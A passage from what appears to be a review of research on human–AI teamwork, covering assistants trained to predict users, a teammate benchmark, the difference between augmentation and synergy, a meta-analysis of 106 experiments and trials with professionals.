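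| Hidden drafts, but no training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of learning to predict the user. The gains of 1.8, 4.1 and 1.1 points are modest, and the first two are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. But training in prediction also raised all three scores without the penalty for effort, by 5.0, 6.3 and 1.1 points. With the penalty, this training meant that the user had to write 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing.

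Training in prediction improved the predictions in coding, where their word overlap with the user's actual replies was 43.8 out of 100 with the training and 12.8 without it. This improvement may explain why prediction helped here but lowered success in the household experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues, where the language models had no such training and often predicted badly.

The trained assistant asked almost no questions in mathematics and coding, where the initial request contained most of the information it needed. In writing tasks, where the request left out much of that information, questions made up a third of its actions. A bonus that kept questions common in all three kinds of task lowered the scores.

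The same language model played the user in training and in testing, and no real users took part. The assistant may therefore have learned that model's particular habits, much as agents trained by self-play learn conventions that only their copies share. Real people are probably harder to predict, and an assistant that wrongly expects an objection could revise a draft that the person would have liked. Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a study with human users.

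### Teammates who don't say what they need

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 team tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. In each task of their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, one scripted teammate causes a problem. Language models classify what the tested model writes, and the classification determines which of its fixed lines the scripted teammate gives next. Any other teammates are language models.

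Each model first does the task alone with all the facts, then with a scripted teammate that behaves well, and finally with one that causes the problem. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score. Gemini 4 Argon with high reasoning effort had the best score, 82.2 out of 100. With default settings, the models scored 20 to 47 points lower when the teammate caused a problem than when it behaved well.

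The next table gives the average default scores of five leading models: Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| What goes wrong | Average score |
|---|---|
| A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 |
| A teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut | 96 |
| A teammate doesn't realise that a fact they hold is important | 88 |
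| A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem | 83 |
| A weaker model has cheated, and the tested model takes over its work | 81 |
| Something the team needs is nobody's job | 73 |
| A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 |
| A teammate demands a worse deal and threatens to leave | 16 |

The models almost always refused when a teammate explicitly demanded an unsafe shortcut. They did worse when they had to notice a need that nobody had stated. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, when an absent colleague's order for £18,640 is due to go out. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. Opus did better in another task, where it noticed that a colleague had scheduled a patient with a latex allergy too late in the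 day. Astra never opened the colleague's list.

A closer study of six models on such tasks found that in 88 of 91 failures, the model had not noticed what a colleague needed. When the models did notice, they acted on it in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy days, when they had more work of their own. An agent that better understood what its colleagues need could avoid many of these failures, provided that it looked for the evidence.

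Negotiations went wrong for a different reason. The five leading models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs but then accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%. They reached the best joint deal in only 14%, compared with 84% when the teammate behaved normally. As in rock, paper, scissors, the models had the information and didn't act on it, and more reasoning made them give in more often. The regret was small, though, because their deals still captured 95% of the best joint value on average.

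These results come from teams without people, and the scripted reactions limit what they can show about human colleagues. A scripted colleague who has gone quiet returns to the work only if the language models that judge the model's message give it the right label. Two people labelled a sample of 40 such messages and agreed with the judges on 82.5% of them. That supports the labels but not the scripted reactions, since a real colleague might return after a clumsy apology or stay silent after a perfect one.

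## Testing whether the team beats its better member

Suppose a person working alone gets 75% of a set of tasks right, an AI working alone gets 80%, and the two together get 78%. The team did better than the person, which researchers call augmentation, but worse than the AI. It therefore did not achieve synergy, which means beating the better member. An experiment that never tested the AI alone would show a gain of three percentage points, but not that the AI does better by itself.

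### What a fair test needs

A fair test has three conditions (the person alone, the AI alone and the team) and uses the same tasks, or equally difficult ones, in each. It gives two results:

augmentation = team − person = 78 − 75 = 3

synergy = team − better member = 78 − 80 = −2

Chance makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. If the person, the AI and the team are all really right 75% of the time, but each measured score is typically off by 3 points, the higher of the person's and the AI's scores will average about 76.7%, so the team will seem to fall short by about 1.7 points. Testers can avoid this by using one batch of tasks to pick the better member and another to compare that member with the team.

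Accuracy is only part of the reward. An accountant who sorts 15 invoices an hour alone and 30 with an AI gets about 23 right an hour instead of 11, even if accuracy rises only from 75% to 78%. Some errors also matter more than others. Out of 1,000 cases, an AI might make 190 ordinary errors that lose 1 point each and 10 serious ones that lose 50 each, losing 690 points in total. A team that makes 218 ordinary errors and two serious ones is less accurate but loses 318 points.

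If only the person knows the goal, the AI can't do the task alone. Testers can still compare the team with the person alone, as in the AssistanceZero study, where people needed fewer actions to build a house with the AI's help. They can also test the team with the AI told the goal, and compare the results to see how much the team loses when the AI has to infer it.

The test should last for many rounds, because people need time to learn what their partner does well. A team whose accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 84% over 30 rounds averages 77%, which is below an AI whose accuracy stays at 80%, but the team averages 82% in the last ten rounds. People working alone need the same practice and feedback, or the team may seem better only because its human member learned more about the task.

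It also helps to ask both partners for separate answers and combine them by a fixed rule. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, such combinations were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different errors. The study covered over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. If a fixed rule beats a team that works together, the team is failing to use some of what its members know.

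Neither partner has to model the other for this to work, but the rule must use more than each partner's overall accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a theorem that synergy is generally impossible without more information. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, a rule based only on their overall accuracy gives no reason to choose the less accurate one, so the team can only match its better member. To do better, the rule must also use information that varies from case to case, such as each partner's confidence or whether an invoice is handwritten.

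A test of whether partner models help should vary both the AI's model of the person and the person's model of the AI. In the balloon example, the literal pair gained only when both partners changed, so an experimenter who changed one at a time would have concluded that modelling was useless or slightly harmful. A better design has four groups, with the AI's partner model switched on or off and the person trained or not trained to predict the AI.

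### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched for experiments that reported all three conditions. They found 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes, in papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect by Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

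| Experiments | Team compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | Better member | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better member | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | Better member | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | Better member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

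On average, the AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member. The average is a poor guide to how any particular team will do, because results differed far more between experiments than chance would explain. The estimated gain over people working alone may also be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing this gain were more likely to be published, but found no similar signs for studies showing teams beating their better member.

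In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

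This suggests giving each partner the parts of the task it does better. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. A later and larger automated review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found that teams with some division of labour had more synergy (p = 0.031). A fixed division is a convention that requires the designer, but not the partners, to know who is good at what.

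Synergy depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), by Cabrera and colleagues. Before answering, participants saw an AI's answer and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of example.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
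|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in their number of possible answers. A review is either real or fake, while the birds belonged to ten classes. Someone unsure about a bird may recognise the right answer once the AI suggests it. A suggestion doesn't help in this way with a review, because the person already has both possible answers in mind.

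The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, which may also have affected the results. A person who is better than the AI can match the better member by ignoring the AI's advice, and needs to accept only a few good suggestions to do better than they would alone, while a person who is worse has to accept the AI's answer in most disagreements just to match it. Some of the pattern could therefore come from letting the weaker partner decide.

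Explanations of the AI's answers and displays of its confidence made no significant difference on average. This seems odd, since both should help people judge when the AI is right.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason. They checked whether participants in the same 74 papers could learn how reliable the AI was. A typical study had a single session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

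This table shows synergy with and without feedback. The intervals contain the true value with 95% probability under the statistical model.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

(The differences are separate estimates, so they don't exactly equal one column minus the other.)

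Across all conditions, the evidence for a link between feedback and synergy is weak. It is much stronger where the AI explained its answers, although only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to distrust.

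None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so something else about the studies might explain the difference. For example, researchers who give feedback might tend to choose tasks that people do better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average synergy of 0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was better. If the person was better in 66% of the comparisons with feedback and 37% of those without, the averages would be 0.12 and −0.17, as in the table, even if feedback had no effect.

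Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time controlling for one other feature of the studies, and feedback was associated with higher synergy every time. This makes it less likely that a single recorded feature explains the association, but a combination of features, or one that nobody recorded, still could. The researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their May 2026 preprint had the more confident title *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*.

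They also examined three studies that had published results for each round. People learned to follow a better AI only when they had useful information about its reliability. This fits the finding that people can learn an AI's error boundary if it is simple enough. It also means that the average over a whole session can understate what a team achieves after the person has learned when to follow the AI.

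### Two trials with professionals

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July). Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

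Pairs without AI produced proposals 0.24 standard deviations better than those of individuals without AI. The improvement over the same baseline was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI, so one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI were also the most likely to write a proposal in the top 10%, with a chance of about 15%, compared with 5.8% for individuals without AI.

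This is good evidence of augmentation, but the experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it can't show synergy. The omission matters because the AI wrote more than 75% of the sentences in many of the final proposals. The AI might have done as well by itself, or much worse without the professionals' knowledge of the business.

One result suggests that people were still needed to choose among ideas. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI (picking at random would give 20%). The participants with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been too agreeable, or that people understood ideas less deeply when an AI had helped to write them. They also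 expect people's "theories of the AI mind" to affect how well people work with AI, but the experiment did not measure these theories.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a three-way test. The researchers randomly assigned 288 participants, also researchers, to 103 teams, which had seven hours to check a published social science study. Each team tried to reproduce the main results from the original data and code, looked for errors, and proposed further checks. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some were led by ChatGPT. People in the AI-led teams could not read the article, data or code themselves and had to follow ChatGPT's guidance.

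| Average result | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

ChatGPT did not help the researchers reproduce results, though the 94% success rate left little room for improvement. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI (p = 0.006 after adjusting for differences between the teams). The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant.

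People were the stronger partner here and controlled how they used the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues usually found synergy under these conditions, so the trial is a reason not to treat that pattern as a rule. Each team had only one day and one study, with little chance to learn when ChatGPT was reliable. Teams with more experience of AI found errors somewhat sooner, but this could easily be chance. Participants also became co-authors of the paper regardless of how well they did, so some AI-assisted teams may have left too much of the work to ChatGPT.

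People still wrote the prompts for the AI-led teams and ran code when ChatGPT could not, so these teams are not a true AI-alone condition. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower limit on what an autonomous system could do. The trial used ChatGPT models from 2024, and today's coding agents would almost certainly do much better.

### What a stronger AI does to the baseline

Most of these results come from old AI systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. A stronger AI usually raises the team's score, but it also raises the score the team has to beat.

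In the earlier example, the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 95% of cases, so a team that always picked the right partner could gain 15 points over the AI. With a new AI that is right 95% of the time, at least one is right in 98.75% of cases, and the possible gain is under 4 points. If the real team improves from 78% to 90% with the new AI, augmentation rises from 3 points to 15, but synergy falls from −2 to −5. The team is much better than before, but the case for replacing it with the AI alone is also stronger.

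The possible gain does not always shrink so fast. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares Gemini and Sonnet on the same questions. In one set of 717 questions, unassisted people averaged 46.1%, Gemini 48.8% and Sonnet 53.4%. An ideal rule that always chose the right partner would have reached 66.3% with Gemini and 70.4% with Sonnet, about 17 points above either AI alone. But the best practical rules for choosing between the AI's answer and an unassisted person's reached only 48.8% and 53.2%, no better than the AI alone. People answered some questions correctly that Sonnet got wrong, but the rules did not reliably identify those questions.

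However, synergy with a language model is possible. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared people, a language model, and a team of both at deciding how much stock to order, all with the help of a standard planning algorithm. The team scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 for its better member (p = 0.0001). But the test used only three versions of the inventory problem, and the p-value reflects differences between participants, so it doesn't show that the result would hold for other inventory problems.

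A company that wants only the highest score should compare its team with the best AI available, and repeat the comparison when a new model appears. If the law requires a person to decide, or the AI can't be trusted to pursue the right goal, using the AI alone is not an option and augmentation is the more useful measure.

### Finding the model at fault

A low score doesn't show which partner has misjudged the other, so testers can give one partner the information it seems to lack and leave everything else unchanged. If telling the AI the goal solves the problem, for example, the AI had probably inferred the wrong goal.

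Researchers should also check whether people are cooperating with the AI or just copying it. Copying can help only on questions the AI can answer alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that in Riedl and Weidmann's data, people who benefited more from the AI on those questions also tended to benefit more on questions it could not answer alone (a correlation of 0.80), so they must have been doing more than copying.

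The table lists common problems and the tests that would identify their cause. In some cases neither partner's model is at fault.

| Symptom | Probable fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps making the same correction | The AI's model of the person's goal | Tell the AI the goal and see whether the corrections stop |
| The AI follows the request, but the result fails because the person had a fact wrong | The AI's model of the person's beliefs | Tell the AI what the person wrongly believes and see whether it raises the problem |
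| The person can't check or use what the AI hands over | The AI's model of the person's skill | Tell the AI the person's skill level and see whether its help becomes usable |
| The team does worse than the AI alone | The person's model of the AI's abilities | Compare how often the person accepts right and wrong answers, then give feedback and compare again |
| Results drop just after an update to the AI | The person's model, which is out of date | Give some users the old version back, and compare experienced users with new ones |
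| Both sides hold back although both would gain by cooperating | Either side's model of the other's goals | Give each side reliable evidence of what the other wants |
| The AI does well with its training partners and badly with people | The AI's model of how partners behave | Pair it with separately trained agents, then retrain it with more varied partners |
| The AI predicts the person correctly but doesn't adapt | Neither model; the AI fails to use its own | Compare its actions with the best response to its predictions |
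| The partners get in each other's way, and the AI acts much faster | Possibly neither model; the timing | Slow the AI to human speed without changing its policy, as in the Overcooked timing experiment |
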